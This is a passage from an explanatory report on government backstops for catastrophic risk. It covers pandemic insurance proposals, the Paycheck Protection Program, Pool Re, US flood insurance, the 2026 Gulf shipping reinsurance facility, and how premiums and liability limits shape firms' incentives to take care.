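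- Larger businesses could buy up to $50 million of cover each, and insurers would assess their claims in the usual way. A new government reinsurer, Pandemic Re, would carry most of the risk.

Small businesses would pay only for the insurers' share of the risk. In the first year, the government would carry up to $735 billion of a possible $750 billion for no premium. Testimony on the plan to the House Financial Services Committee (2020) acknowledged that this was a subsidy. Large businesses would pay a risk-based price for both shares.

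The insurer Zurich drafted another plan, based on federal crop insurance. Insurers could keep none, 5 percent or 10 percent of each policy's risk. The table compares the five arrangements, with Chubb's two parts listed separately.

| Proposal | Trigger | Insurers' share | Limit on payments | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic Risk Insurance Act | Federal health emergency with over $250 million of insured losses | Deductible, then 5% | $750 billion a year | Set by insurers under state rules |
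| Business Continuity Protection Program | Presidential emergency and state closure order | None in the basic programme | None | Same percentage of covered revenue for everyone |
| Chubb, small businesses | Federal emergency and closure order | 6%, up to $15 billion in the first year | $750 billion | Insurers' share only |
| Chubb, large businesses | Federal emergency and closure order | 5%, up to $15 billion in the first year | $400 billion | Risk-based, for both shares |
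| Zurich | Federal emergency and state closure order | None, 5% or 10% | None | 2% or 3% of the cover, with a federal subsidy |

Zurich's plan was the only one to give a price. A small business would pay 2 percent of its maximum payout each year, so premiums would cover the claims if a full payout happened once in 50 years. The 3 percent rate for businesses with 500 or more employees would cover a full payout every 33 years. Neither calculation includes running costs.

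### The British, French and European proposals

Insurers in Britain also wanted the state to carry most of the risk. A group led by the insurance executive Stephen Catlin proposed a government-backed reinsurer called Pandemic Re, unrelated to Chubb's. In July 2020 the Lloyd's of London insurance market suggested a broader one, Black Swan Re, which could also cover other disasters that strike the whole economy at once.

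The British government adopted neither, but it created a much smaller scheme. From September 2021, organisers of live events could buy insurance against cancellation because of COVID-19 restrictions, with up to £750 million of government support. The scheme closed a year later. It did not cover poor ticket sales, and businesses such as restaurants and shops could not use it.

French insurers proposed a compulsory scheme in June 2020, with fixed payments to small firms and state reinsurance for the largest losses. Businesses objected to paying another compulsory charge during a recession, and the finance ministry dropped the idea that December. It preferred to encourage firms to build up their own reserves.

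The European Union's insurance regulator, EIOPA, published options in July 2020 for sharing pandemic losses between businesses, insurers, governments and the EU, but the EU did not create a scheme. In December 2024 EIOPA and the European Central Bank proposed European reinsurance again, this time for natural disasters such as floods.

### Why Congress did not act

Maloney's bill never reached a vote, and a revised version in the next Congress also failed. The main obstacle was that the insurers who were supposed to share the risk did not want to. In *Insurers Group To Promote Pandemic Backstop Alternative to Congress*, APCIA's president, David Sampson, calls any risk uninsurable if "the same thing happens everywhere at the same time". But Chubb, Farmers and Marsh thought the industry could carry a limited share. The dispute was partly about how much insurers were willing to lose, since Chubb's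 two programmes together would have exposed them to only $30 billion in the first year.

The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation warned that if Congress made participation compulsory, as it did for terrorism, insurers might stop selling business-interruption cover, which would leave firms uninsured against interruptions caused by fires and storms as well. It also doubted that insurers had enough staff to assess millions of claims at once. Paying claims by formula would solve the staffing problem, but would give some firms more than they lost and others less.

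Losses also depended on government decisions. To price the cover, an insurer would have to predict how long governors would keep restaurants closed, as well as how a virus might spread. The insurer would also struggle to separate losses caused by a closure order from those caused by customers choosing to stay home.

A federal scheme would have changed governors' incentives too, since closing businesses would have brought federal money into the state. This could have encouraged early closures that save lives, or closures that last longer than necessary. Under the insurers' plan, the President would have had to approve each state's request, which might have limited unnecessarily long closures. None of the plans charged a state more if it was badly prepared for a pandemic.

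Some plans encouraged or required businesses to take precautions. Zurich's plan offered a 0.5 percent discount to firms with approved measures to reduce their risk, and the trade associations' plan required businesses to follow federal health guidance. These steps could reduce infections at work or help a firm reopen, but no single business can prevent a pandemic. Moral hazard among policyholders was therefore a smaller concern than in nuclear power.

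Weak demand was also a problem. Businesses had ignored PathogenRX before 2020, and afterwards they had seen the government help firms that had paid no premium. Chubb expected about 90 percent of small businesses to accept cover if refusing it meant losing access to federal aid, but only about 30 percent of large businesses to buy it in an open market. Small businesses might not have believed they would lose aid, because Congress would have been under great pressure to help uninsured firms as well. The expectation of aid discourages firms from buying insurance, a problem known as charity hazard, and a voluntary backstop cannot remove it unless the government can refuse aid in an emergency.

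Lenders also did not support pandemic cover as they had supported terrorism insurance, because many firms had gone without pandemic cover since the exclusions of the 2000s and could still borrow. By the time Congress considered the proposals, it had paid out hundreds of billions of dollars in relief, which made a permanent scheme less urgent. These explanations fit the evidence, but it is hard to say which mattered most because no proposal came to a vote.

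### The Paycheck Protection Program

The closest American substitute for pandemic insurance was the Paycheck Protection Program, which Congress created in March 2020. It offered small businesses, generally those with up to 500 employees, loans for payroll and certain other costs. The government forgave the loans if businesses spent the money as the rules required. The programme had disbursed $762 billion by April 18, 2021, slightly more than the annual limit in Maloney's bill, and eventually disbursed about $800 billion.

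The Paycheck Protection Program was fast, and the economist David Autor and nine co-authors estimated in 2022 that 94 percent of small businesses received at least one loan. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation concluded from the programme's speed that an insurance scheme set up in advance might add only modest benefits. It recommended a small automatic programme to pay businesses at the start of a pandemic, which would give Congress time to design further relief.

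The speed made the programme expensive. Autor and the other economists estimated that it preserved 2 to 3 million job-years (one job for one year) at about $170,000 to $260,000 each. Only 23 to 34 percent of the money went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs. The rest went to business owners, shareholders, creditors and suppliers, and about three-quarters of the total ended up with the richest fifth of households.

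These estimates omit some benefits, such as keeping a firm in business so that it could hire again later, but they show that most of the money did not protect jobs at risk. The economists attributed this to the lack of an administrative system for directing help to the firms that needed it. Officials had chosen to pay almost every small business quickly instead of checking which had lost income. The inspector general of the Small Business Administration, which ran the programme, later estimated that $64 billion of the loans were potentially fraudulent.

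A scheme like the Business Continuity Protection Program would also have paid some firms that did not need the money, because its formula depended on closure orders rather than lost revenue. But it would have collected premiums beforehand and excluded industries that governments allowed to stay fully open.

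## Whether a government can charge premiums that reflect catastrophic risk

Public insurers find it hard to price catastrophe cover because they often have no competitors to compare themselves with and, for the rarest losses, no past claims to learn from.

### What the price should include

If a government layer pays out $50 billion once in 250 years on average, its expected cost is $200 million a year. A private insurer would also have to charge for capital. If it set aside the full $50 billion and its investors wanted an extra 6 percent a year, that would add $3 billion a year. The annual premium would then be $3.2 billion, sixteen times the expected loss.

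A state can instead borrow after the disaster. Repaying $50 billion over thirty years at 4 percent interest takes about $2.9 billion a year, almost as much as the private capital would have cost. But taxpayers pay only if the disaster happens, and there is a two-in-three chance that a century passes without it.

The risk to taxpayers still has a cost. A disaster on this scale would probably reduce tax revenue just when the government needed to borrow. Taxes also cost the economy more than they raise, because they discourage some work and investment. If that extra cost is 25 cents per dollar, the expected cost of the layer is $250 million a year. A reasonable charge is therefore somewhat above $200 million but can be far below $3.2 billion.

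A charge that low would drive private insurers out of the layer, since none could match it. A government that wants to keep a private market therefore needs to set its attachment point above the losses that insurers are willing to cover.

The calculation also depends on the odds being right. If the disaster happens once in 50 years, the expected cost is $1 billion a year, and a charge of $200 million includes a hidden subsidy of $800 million a year. The government would be slow to learn of the mistake from experience. The chance of twenty years without a loss is 92 percent at odds of 1 in 250 and 67 percent at odds of 1 in 50, so a clean record would be only weak evidence that the lower odds were right.

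### Charges that ignore precautions

Under the Atomic Energy Act, American reactor operators paid $30 a year for federal indemnity for each thousand kilowatts of thermal capacity, so a 3,000-megawatt (thermal) reactor owed $90,000 a year for up to $500 million of cover. That was enough to cover the expected losses if accidents used up the full $500 million about once in 5,600 reactor-years. Large releases have happened about once in 5,000 to 7,500 reactor-years worldwide, so the fee may have been roughly the right size, although nobody could have known this in 1957.

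The fee was less useful as an incentive. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) points out that it could have encouraged care only in choosing a reactor's maximum output at the design stage. An operator that trained its staff badly or put off repairs paid the same as a careful operator with a reactor of the same size.

The US government charges nothing for terrorism reinsurance until after an attack, so its scheme rewards precautions even less. France and Spain charge for disaster cover in advance, but at flat rates. France adds a surcharge to property insurance premiums, and raised that surcharge from 12 to 20 percent in January 2025. A household whose basic premium is €300 therefore pays a €60 surcharge, whether it lives on a flood plain or a hill. Spain's public insurer, the Consorcio de Compensación de Seguros, set its 2018 rate for homes at 7 cents per €1,000 of insured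 value, or €14 a year for a home insured for €200,000.

When disaster cover is funded by a flat surcharge on ordinary property insurance, owners cannot drop it without giving up the whole policy, so most people have it and the insurer is not left with only the riskiest homes. The price is low because so many people pay. But a flat surcharge gives builders no reason to avoid flood plains, so the state has to discourage building there through planning rules.

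### Britain's Pool Re

Pool Re, which reinsures terrorism cover for commercial property in Great Britain, charges premiums every year and pays the Treasury for its guarantee. Owned by the insurers that use it, Pool Re began in 1993, after IRA bombings had made it impossible to insure buildings in major cities against terrorism. Pool Re (2026) reports in its annual accounts that it has paid £634 million for 13 certified attacks and has never drawn on the Treasury's guarantee.

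Its resources on March 31, 2026 were:

| Who pays, from the first loss upwards | Amount |
|---|---|
| Insurers, through their retentions | £0.45 billion |
| Pool Re's investment fund, first part | £0.45 billion |
| Investors in a catastrophe bond | £0.10 billion |
| Private reinsurers | £2.75 billion |
| Pool Re's investment fund, remainder | £6.99 billion |
| Treasury, from premiums Pool Re has already paid it | £2.37 billion |
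| Treasury, through loans | No limit |

In the year to March 2026, insurers paid Pool Re £266.7 million to reinsure property and business income worth £2.3 trillion, or about £116 per £1 million of cover. The Treasury received £233.1 million for its guarantee, made up of half the premiums (£131.9 million) and a quarter of Pool Re's surplus (£101.2 million). The surplus came mainly from investments, which earned £493.5 million. A good year in the bond market therefore raises what Pool Re pays for the guarantee, even if the terrorist threat has not changed.

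The Treasury's fee probably more than covers its risk. The fee would pay for a £25 billion loss above Pool Re's other resources once every 107 years, even if Pool Re never repaid the loan.

Private reinsurance offers a rough check on those odds. Pool Re spent £52.2 million on it during the year, or 1.9 percent of the £2.75 billion of cover. If reinsurers expect at least to break even, they must think the chance of losing the whole amount is no more than 1.9 percent a year, or about once in 53 years. The Treasury's loans start at losses more than £9 billion higher, so the chance of needing them must be lower still. This method gives a government only a maximum for the odds, and it works wherever private investors will take a layer of losses below the government's own.

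The private market has also taken a growing share. In March 2025, Pool Re (2025) announced that more than 60 reinsurers had increased their cover from £2.4 billion to £2.75 billion. A year later, Pool Re renewed the cover at a risk-adjusted price 14 percent lower. In April 2026, during the war in Iran, it sold another £100 million catastrophe bond, which paid investors a lower return than the previous one.

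### The 2025 restructuring

Until April 2025, Pool Re charged for each insured property according to its zone, using a tariff agreed with the Treasury. It now uses an actuarial model to set one annual premium for each insurer's whole portfolio (Pool Re, 2024). An insurer can lower its premium by choosing a retention above the required minimum. Total retentions rose from £275 million before the change to £452 million, then to £536 million in April 2026.

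Pool Re kept a rule that insurers must reinsure all their eligible terrorism business with it. Without the rule, insurers could reinsure only the buildings they thought its model underpriced, so the rule protects Pool Re when its estimates are wrong. Pool Re also smooths changes in premiums, which spares insurers sudden increases but means that premiums can lag behind the model's estimates.

Model-based pricing affects building owners only if insurers pass it on. Jonathan Gray, Pool Re's chief underwriting officer, thinks that if the security industry introduces security ratings under a new law on protecting public venues from attack, underwriters might use them in their scoring. For now, the premium an insurer pays depends on its portfolio and retention, and a shop that installs barriers may see no saving.

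About 95 percent of small firms have no terrorism insurance. In April 2026 Pool Re began offering a discount to insurers that include terrorism cover in standard policies for small firms at little or no extra cost. The discount should get more firms covered, but it does not depend on how well the firms protect their premises.

### American flood insurance

Floods are much easier to price than terrorism because they happen every year. But most people who buy flood insurance in the United States are homeowners, who can vote against higher premiums. Congress created the National Flood Insurance Program in 1968, when few private insurers would cover floods. It deliberately undercharged owners of existing buildings so that towns would join and accept restrictions on new construction in flood plains. Congress expected new buildings to replace the subsidised ones over time, but many remained.

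For newer houses, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which runs the programme, set prices mainly by flood zone and elevation. Two houses in the same zone and at the same height relative to the expected flood level could have the same rate, even if one was next to a river and the other was half a mile away.

The US National Flood Insurance Program did not collect enough in premiums to cover its worst years. It owed the Treasury more than $17 billion after the 2005 hurricanes and $24 billion after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. In 2017 it reached its borrowing limit of $30.4 billion, and Congress cancelled $16 billion of the debt. It borrowed again in February 2025, which brought the total to $22.5 billion. At 3 percent interest, this debt costs $675 million a year, or roughly $140 for each of about 4.7 million policies, and current policyholders pay it regardless of the risk to their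 own homes.

Congress tried to end many of the discounts in 2012. The Biggert-Waters Act raised premiums by 25 percent a year for second homes, businesses and properties that had flooded repeatedly, and made many buyers of older houses pay the full price immediately. Homeowners protested, and in 2014 Congress reversed many of the changes, ordered refunds and limited yearly increases to 18 percent for most main homes.

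FEMA introduced a new pricing method, Risk Rating 2.0, for new policies in October 2021 and for renewals the following April. It estimates each property's expected loss from flood models, the distance to water, the height of the ground floor and the cost of rebuilding. FEMA expected 23 percent of existing policyholders to pay less at their first renewal, 66 percent to pay up to $10 a month more, and 11 percent to face larger increases.

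The limits on yearly increases still apply, so existing customers reach the new price slowly. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2023 that the median premium was $689 a year and would have to rise to $1,288 to reflect the full risk. At 18 percent a year, that takes four renewals, or fourteen for a homeowner who pays a tenth of the full price. The auditors expected 95 percent of policies to reach the full price by 2037, by which time the programme would have lost about $27 billion in premiums.

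Some owners have responded by dropping their cover, though it is hard to say how many. The number of policies in the programme fell from about 5 million in 2021 to about 4.7 million by early 2024, but it had been falling since 2009, when it peaked at about 5.7 million, and some customers had moved to private insurers. The Associated Press reported in 2023 that FEMA expected to have about a million fewer policyholders by the end of the decade. If those who leave go uninsured and the government helps them after a flood anyway, taxpayers will lose part of what they gained from accurate prices.

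The auditors recommended charging everyone the full price and helping poorer households through a separate payment based on income. An owner who raised a house above flood level would then keep the whole saving in premiums, and Congress could see what the help cost. Under the present limits, the biggest discounts go to whoever was underpaying most, including wealthy owners on the coast. Louisiana and nine other states nevertheless sued in 2023 to stop the new method.

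### Gulf shipping in 2026

The American government tried to reinsure ships in the Persian Gulf during a crisis. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026, and the next day several large marine insurers gave notice that they would cancel war cover in the region. On March 3, President Trump ordered the U.S. International Development Finance Corporation (DFC), an agency that usually supports American investment in poorer countries, to insure all Gulf shipping "at a very reasonable price".

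The Congressional Research Service's *DFC Shipping Reinsurance Facility* (2026) reports that DFC pledged $20 billion on March 6, almost ten times its largest active commitment, and that private insurers later added $20 billion. Chubb (2026) announced that it would lead the scheme, set prices and terms, and handle claims, while the government decided which ships were eligible.

American insurers were to bear half of the risk. This gave the scheme a protection against underpricing that the flood programme lacks, because Chubb and its partners would lose money if the price was too low. It also made the President's promise hard to keep, because insurers would have had little reason to charge less than the market price. DFC is legally required to minimise the cost to taxpayers, and the Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress examine whether this conflicted with the promise.

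Before the war, the market price of insurance for one passage through the Strait of Hormuz was about 0.25 percent of a ship's value, or $250,000 for a $100 million tanker. It rose quickly to a peak of 10 percent and was still 3 to 8 percent in June (Recamara, 2026, *War-risk insurance braces for prolonged elevated premiums as Hormuz ceasefire buckles*). A 5 percent premium is enough, before expenses, to pay for the total loss of one ship in twenty. Nobody could test whether those odds were right while the fighting kept changing them.

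The programme also looked small for its purpose. (Re)in Asia cites a JPMorgan estimate that 329 oil tankers in the region could need $352 billion of cover, almost nine times the $40 billion available.

In November 2026, DFC told Al-Monitor that the programme had still not issued a single policy (*Nine months into Iran war*, 2026), even though the American military was by then helping more than 30 ships a day through the strait. London insurers had kept selling war cover, although attacks on ships reached a wartime record in October.

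One reason was that the federal cover depended on naval convoys. Chubb's chief executive, Evan Greenberg, said in April that shipowners would have to buy the insurance to join a convoy, but that the convoys had not yet begun (Schuler, 2026, *Chubb Says U.S. Hormuz Insurance Backstop Stalled*). Shipowners could also buy private cover. A representative of the marine insurer NorthStandard told Riviera that the market was still providing insurance and that the American scheme missed this point (*Trump mandated US$20bn maritime reinsurance plan misses what is at stake*). In June, Chubb launched a separate group of insurers at Lloyd's to provide more private cover (Hughes, 2026, *Chubb leads consortium for Hormuz shipping cover*).

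Many shipowners kept their ships away because they feared for the crews, and cheaper insurance could not change that. Because the programme went unused, there is no evidence of whether its price would have covered the losses. The episode does show that private insurers can return, at a much higher price, before a new public scheme sells its first policy. DFC normally requires applicants to seek private cover first and show that it is inadequate, which became harder once the market had recovered.

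### Unknown odds and unpopular prices

Government premiums have failed to reflect risk, sometimes because nobody knew the probability of a loss and sometimes because the government had a good estimate but could not charge the price it implied.

| Scheme | What determines the charge | Does a safer customer pay less? |
|---|---|---|
| American nuclear indemnity | Reactor's thermal capacity | No |
| American terrorism reinsurance | Federal payments after an attack | No |
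| Pool Re | Model of each insurer's portfolio, with smoothing | Only if the insurer passes on the saving |
| French disaster cover | Percentage of the property premium | Only if the basic premium is lower |
| Spanish disaster cover | Insured value and type of property | No |
| American flood insurance | Model of each property, with limits on increases | Yes, but often after a delay |
| Gulf shipping facility | Chubb's judgement | Untested, since nobody bought it |

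Flood insurance is the clearest case of politics keeping premiums too low for the risk. FEMA can check its estimates against thousands of claims, and since 2021 it has calculated a full price for every house, but Congress has prevented it from charging that price to many customers. Those customers know they would pay more, while the cost to each taxpayer is small and hard to see.

The difficulty of pricing the nuclear indemnity came more from ignorance than from politics, since better politics would not have produced a reliable estimate of the odds of an accident. For AI, where the odds are similarly unknown, Trout proposes a fee based on surveys of experts.

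The United States charges nothing for terrorism reinsurance, while Britain has collected premiums for more than thirty years. Both face the same difficulty in predicting attacks, so uncertainty alone does not explain the American policy. Britain's price may be wrong, but the premiums have helped build a £7.4 billion fund that would pay before taxpayers did. Charging was probably easier in Britain because the customers were businesses and no private alternative existed when the scheme began. American insurers are used to free federal reinsurance and would see any charge as a new cost.

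Unknown odds and political opposition to higher premiums call for different remedies. Better models help when the odds are unknown, but they would not have stopped Congress from reversing the increases in flood insurance premiums in 2014. An independent body that sets premiums, with separate help for customers who cannot afford them, would do more to prevent such reversals. When the odds are unknown, a government can still charge a provisional premium, keep the money in a reserve and sell part of the risk to private investors to see what price they demand for taking it.

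### Charging safer customers less

A government may know which of two plants is safer without knowing how likely either is to have a catastrophe. It could then base its charges on a safety score:

charge = s × r

Here r is the plant's score, which is higher for more dangerous plants, and s is the charge per point. The ratio between two plants' charges depends only on their scores, so it can be right even if s is wrong.

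An owner's incentive to improve safety still depends on s. Suppose the expected cost to the government is $2 million a year for a plant with a score of 1 and $6 million for one with a score of 3. If the government sets s ten times too low, their owners pay $200,000 and $600,000. A safety measure that costs $1 million a year and lowers the score from 3 to 1 would prevent $4 million of expected losses a year but save the owner only $400,000 in charges. The owner would not buy it, even though the government had ranked the plants correctly.

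A government can set premiums without estimating the odds of a catastrophe by deciding how much money to raise and dividing that total according to relative risk. Suppose forty chemical plants must contribute $80 million a year to a reserve, and half have a risk score of 1 and half a score of 3. The scores add up to 80, so each point costs $1 million. A safe plant pays $1 million and a dangerous one pays $3 million, so an owner who lowers a plant's score from 3 to 1 saves nearly $2 million a year. This saving is less than the true benefit of the change, but it is enough to pay for many precautions.

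Collecting a fixed total gives the industry no reward for becoming safer as a whole. If all forty plants improved their scores to 1, each would pay $2 million, the same as if all had stayed at 3. An owner would pay less only by improving relative to the others, and so might be reluctant to share safety lessons with competitors. The retrospective premiums in American nuclear power instead reward operators for helping one another. A government could reduce the problem by lowering the total when the whole industry becomes safer, but it would need some evidence of how much the risk had fallen.

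The scores also have to predict the losses being insured. The flood programme gives discounts of up to 45 percent to homeowners in towns that do more than the minimum to manage flood risk, and FEMA can compare later claims in those towns with claims elsewhere. There have been too few severe nuclear accidents for such a comparison, so inspectors have to judge plants by their maintenance, training and minor incidents, which may predict ordinary breakdowns better than meltdowns.

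Terrorism adds another difficulty because attackers can switch targets. If guards at one office tower divert attackers to the tower next door, the first owner has earned a discount, but the pool's expected loss may not have changed. Premium differences between owners work best when they reward precautions that reduce total damage, such as stronger glass or better evacuation routes, and that inspectors can verify.

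## Whether backstops make risk-takers pay or move the cost to the public

A premium can raise money for victims and give firms a reason to take care. Many backstops raise money without giving firms that reason, and a simple model of a firm's choice explains why.

### What a firm saves by being careful

Suppose a firm spends x a year on safety, and p(x) is the annual chance of an accident, which falls as x rises. If an accident does damage D, the best level of care for society is the one that minimizes

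x + p(x) × D

Shavell used this model in 1986 to analyse judgment-proof firms, which can lose no more than their assets, A. If the law also caps liability at C, such a firm minimizes

x + p(x) × (the smallest of D, A and C)

For example, a safety measure might cost $20 million a year and cut the annual chance of $100 billion of damage from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The table shows how much the measure would save different parties, including members of a pool like the one for American reactors.

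| Party | Amount at stake | Expected saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| Society | $100 billion | $50 million |
| A firm with $10 billion of assets and no cap | $10 billion | $5 million |
| All 95 members of a pool, together | $15 billion | $7.5 million |
| One pool member | $158 million | $79,000 |

Society should buy the measure, but neither the firm nor the pool member would. The measure would pay for itself only for a firm with at least $40 billion at stake.

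The pool can give victims $15 billion, 50% more than the firm with $10 billion could pay, but a pool member has less than a sixtieth of that firm's financial incentive to take care. Raising more money for victims therefore doesn't necessarily give the operator more reason to be careful. A pool member would also lose its own plant in an accident. If the plant is worth $5 billion, this adds $2.5 million a year to the member's saving, but the total is still far below $20 million.

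The same gap affects the decision whether to operate the plant. Even with the safety measure, the plant costs society $70 million a year in precautions and expected damage. If it earns $40 million a year before those costs, it should close. But an owner with $10 billion of assets who skips the measure expects to lose only $10 million a year to accidents, which leaves an expected profit of $30 million a year.

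The calculations so far assume strict liability. Under a negligence rule, a firm that takes proper care owes nothing, so Shavell finds that it will start taking that care at a lower level of assets. In this example, buying the measure would remove an expected liability of one-thousandth of the firm's assets, so a firm with more than $20 billion would buy it, compared with $40 billion under strict liability. This advantage depends on courts being able to tell what proper care was. Under strict liability, victims don't have to argue about that, but a firm that could not pay in full has less incentive to take care than it would under negligence.

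The possibility of bankruptcy also makes safety slightly cheaper, a small effect in the other direction, because a firm that goes bankrupt after an accident would have lost the money it spent on safety anyway. Trout notes that this matters little when accidents are rare. Here it is worth about $10,000 a year.

### How insurers and fellow members can help

Compulsory insurance could give the firm a reason to pay for the safety measure. A fair premium to cover the full $100 billion would be $100 million a year without the measure and $50 million with it, so spending $20 million on the measure would save the firm money. Like other judgment-proof firms, it probably wouldn't buy this insurance voluntarily.

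All this assumes that the insurer can see whether the firm has taken the measure. If it cannot, the premium stays the same and the firm saves nothing by taking the measure, whereas without insurance it would have saved $5 million. Shavell expects insurers to find equipment easier to check than behaviour, such as how well a utility trains its reactor operators. Full private cover for a catastrophe of this size would also probably be unavailable.

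A government could instead require firms to hold more assets, but Shavell points out that this can shut out firms whose activities are worth the risk. Most of the evidence for the problem comes from smaller hazards. Trout cites studies of environmental damage, including one of oil and gas drilling, which found that firms with few assets take less care and that compulsory insurance can improve results.

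In a pool, the other members can do some of the insurer's monitoring. In the example, the 94 other operators would together save $7.4 million a year if the dangerous plant became safer, so they have reason to pay for inspectors. According to *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, the American nuclear operators' property insurer requires its members to join the industry's inspection institute. After one utility ignored warnings, the institute took them to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

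That was a much stronger penalty than a $79,000 saving would suggest. Still, the members' combined stake is too small to justify the $20 million measure. Peer inspection can therefore correct carelessness that threatens the industry, but regulators must require precautions that mainly benefit the public.

### The case against government insurance

Critics argue that governments are worse than private insurers at making firms and households bear their own risks. *The Government, the Market, and the Problem of Catastrophic Loss* (Priest, 1996) compares how well the two pool independent risks, separate high-risk customers from low-risk ones, and control moral hazard.

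Priest argues that the state's size gives it little advantage in pooling risks. A polling company can predict how 80 million people will vote from a sample of about 1,000, and an insurer can likewise make losses predictable with a modest number of independent policies. A government, however, has to accept everyone, including people whose losses will all come at once.

The state does worse on the other two tasks. Private insurers charge young men more for car insurance, which keeps some of them off the road and makes others drive more carefully. Governments are reluctant to treat citizens differently, and voters dislike deductibles. Priest concludes that public insurance mostly redistributes money towards risky activities and may increase total damage.

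His main evidence is federal aid to farmers after Hurricane Andrew in 1992 and the Mississippi floods of 1993. The rules were strict on paper. A farmer who lost a whole crop would receive 42 percent of its expected value with crop insurance and 39 percent without. But committees that included local farmers helped run the programme. One Missouri farmer received $200,000 for flood damage to a property bought three weeks earlier for $138,000. Three counties received 45 percent of the national aid for lost turnip greens, although none had reported planting any before the programme began.

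Epstein (1996), in *Catastrophic Responses to Catastrophic Risks*, argues that political pressure for subsidised insurance leads people to build in the wrong places and in the wrong way. He considers ordinary insurance contracts imperfect but better than the regulation that replaces them. Gron and Sykes, in *Terrorism and Insurance Markets*, doubt that federal terrorism cover could relieve even a temporary shortage, because such laws tend to pass too late. Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act fourteen months after the September 11 attacks.

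Even some economists who support that Act share part of this concern. In earlier work on the programme, Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan warned that some very large insurers could collect premiums for terrorism cover but be liable for only a small part of the claims, leaving taxpayers and other businesses to pay the rest.

These criticisms are strongest where a government sets prices or hands out relief under pressure from those who benefit, but they are weaker as an argument against every backstop. Priest's farm examples concern aid for which farmers paid no premium, and a well-designed backstop is supposed to replace that kind of aid. In his argument about pooling, he also leaves out the state's ability to borrow after a disaster.

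### The case that a rescue will happen anyway

Defenders of backstops argue that if the government will pay after a disaster regardless of what it says beforehand, a scheme with agreed terms may cost the public less than having no scheme.

In *Risk, Responsibility, and the Role of Government*, Moss (2008) describes how expectations of government changed in the United States. In 1887 President Grover Cleveland vetoed drought aid for Texas, arguing that the people should support the government, not the reverse. In 2005 President George W. Bush signed a $10.5 billion aid package within days of Hurricane Katrina and called it a down payment.

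Insurers' withdrawal after September 11 increased this exposure. Chicago's O'Hare Airport had been paying $125,000 a year for $750 million of terrorism cover. After the attacks, insurers offered it $150 million of cover for $6.9 million, about 276 times as much per dollar of cover. Michel-Kerjan and Kunreuther (2018) give this example in *A Successful (Yet Somewhat Untested) Case of Disaster Financing* and argue that the government would probably have faced demands to rescue uninsured companies after another attack.

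Trout argues that the American nuclear and terrorism schemes reduced charity hazard by getting private companies to buy or sell more insurance in return for a predictable layer of federal coverage. He also cites evidence that the terrorism programme created more moral hazard among insurers than similar programmes abroad.

Moss thinks governments can manage moral hazard if they make sure someone monitors risk-taking. Critics predicted that limiting shareholders' liability would make companies reckless, but lenders monitored their borrowers because their own money was at risk. Federal deposit insurance removed depositors' reason to choose a safe bank, so Congress paired it with federal bank supervision. In the 1980s the government loosened the rules for savings and loan associations while increasing their deposit insurance, and many took wild risks.

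The comparison with lenders works less well for catastrophes. A bank watches for anything that could bankrupt its borrower, but it has no financial reason to care whether an accident large enough to do so causes $10 billion of damage or $100 billion. Unlike lenders, accident victims also cannot set terms in advance. Supervision, the remedy used for deposit insurance, is therefore the more useful precedent.

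It is also unclear how much people rely on future aid. Moss says the evidence that federal relief encourages building in dangerous areas is mixed at best, and cites Kunreuther's observation that residents of these areas apparently do not expect relief. If so, free relief still costs taxpayers money, but withdrawing it would not make those residents much more careful. Large companies and their lenders probably think more carefully about the prospect of a rescue than homeowners do.

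### What would have happened without the schemes

In 2014, Tom LaTourrette and Noreen Clancy of RAND tried to estimate what terrorist attacks would cost the American government without a backstop. They compared uninsured losses from American natural disasters since 1989 with federal disaster aid, and found that aid rose by about a dollar for each extra dollar of uninsured loss. They assumed that without the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, the share of businesses with terrorism cover would fall from 63 to 21 percent.

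On these assumptions, an attack that caused $14 billion to $26 billion of losses would cost the federal government $1.5 billion to $7 billion more without the Act. If losses exceeded roughly $50 billion, the government would spend more with the Act, because the Treasury would pay a large part of the insured claims.

Both assumptions are uncertain. The assumed fall in cover is based on surveys and forecasts made before earlier renewals. The dollar-for-dollar relationship depends heavily on three very costly observations, and leaving out one or more of them produces estimates from 32 cents to $1.30. The aid went to households and local governments as well as businesses. But insurers and policyholders must now cover more than twice as much in losses as in 2014 before taxpayers bear any lasting cost, so the Act probably now saves the government money in larger attacks too.

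A saving for the Treasury is also not necessarily a saving for the public, because under the Act businesses pay, through premiums and surcharges, for losses that taxpayers might otherwise have covered.

The state does not always step in, either. National Affairs' *Insuring against Catastrophic Risk* cites a Congressional Budget Office figure that insurers paid only $80 billion of the $114 billion that homeowners lost to natural disasters in 2023. Disaster relief covered some of the rest, and households bore the remainder.

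In the other cases, governments could not easily have let Tokyo's electricity fail, let every airline stop flying or left closed businesses without cash, but they did not need to give investors in TEPCO and the airlines the same protection. The Gulf shipping scheme went unused, which suggests that the state can sometimes stay out altogether.

The argument that rescue is unavoidable gives governments good reason to promise in advance to protect victims and essential services, but little reason to protect a company's owners and lenders, who can price the risk and press managers to reduce it.

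### The cases compared

| Case | Who pays first | Who pays next | Who bears the excess | Does payment vary with care? | What the state obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large American reactors | The site's insurers | All reactor operators | Victims, unless Congress acts | Hardly: every reactor has the same maximum | A private nuclear industry, and later an end to its own indemnity |
| Fukushima | TEPCO's compulsory security | The state, which recovers money from all nuclear operators | Electricity customers and taxpayers | No: TEPCO's extra payments follow its finances | Control of TEPCO and a continued power supply |
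| Airlines after September 11 | The airlines' insurers | Taxpayers, through the compensation fund | People whose losses neither covered | No | Continued flights, and fewer lawsuits |
| American terrorism cover | Insurers, up to their deductibles | The Treasury and insurers, with surcharges on businesses later | Policyholders, above $100 billion | Only through insurers' own prices | A duty on insurers to offer cover |
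| British terrorism cover | Insurers, up to their retentions | Pool Re's fund and private reinsurers | The Treasury, through loans | Partly, if insurers pass on their savings | A yearly fee |
| American pandemic relief | Businesses, few of which had cover | Taxpayers, through forgiven loans | Businesses and their workers | No | Rules on how firms spent the money |

The critics' best evidence is in the payment column, which shows that in all six cases the party that controls the risk pays the government little or no more for being careless. The last column supports the defenders where governments set up schemes beforehand and could ask for something in return. After an accident or attack, governments had to bargain with companies that they could not allow to stop working.

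### When a backstop preserves incentives

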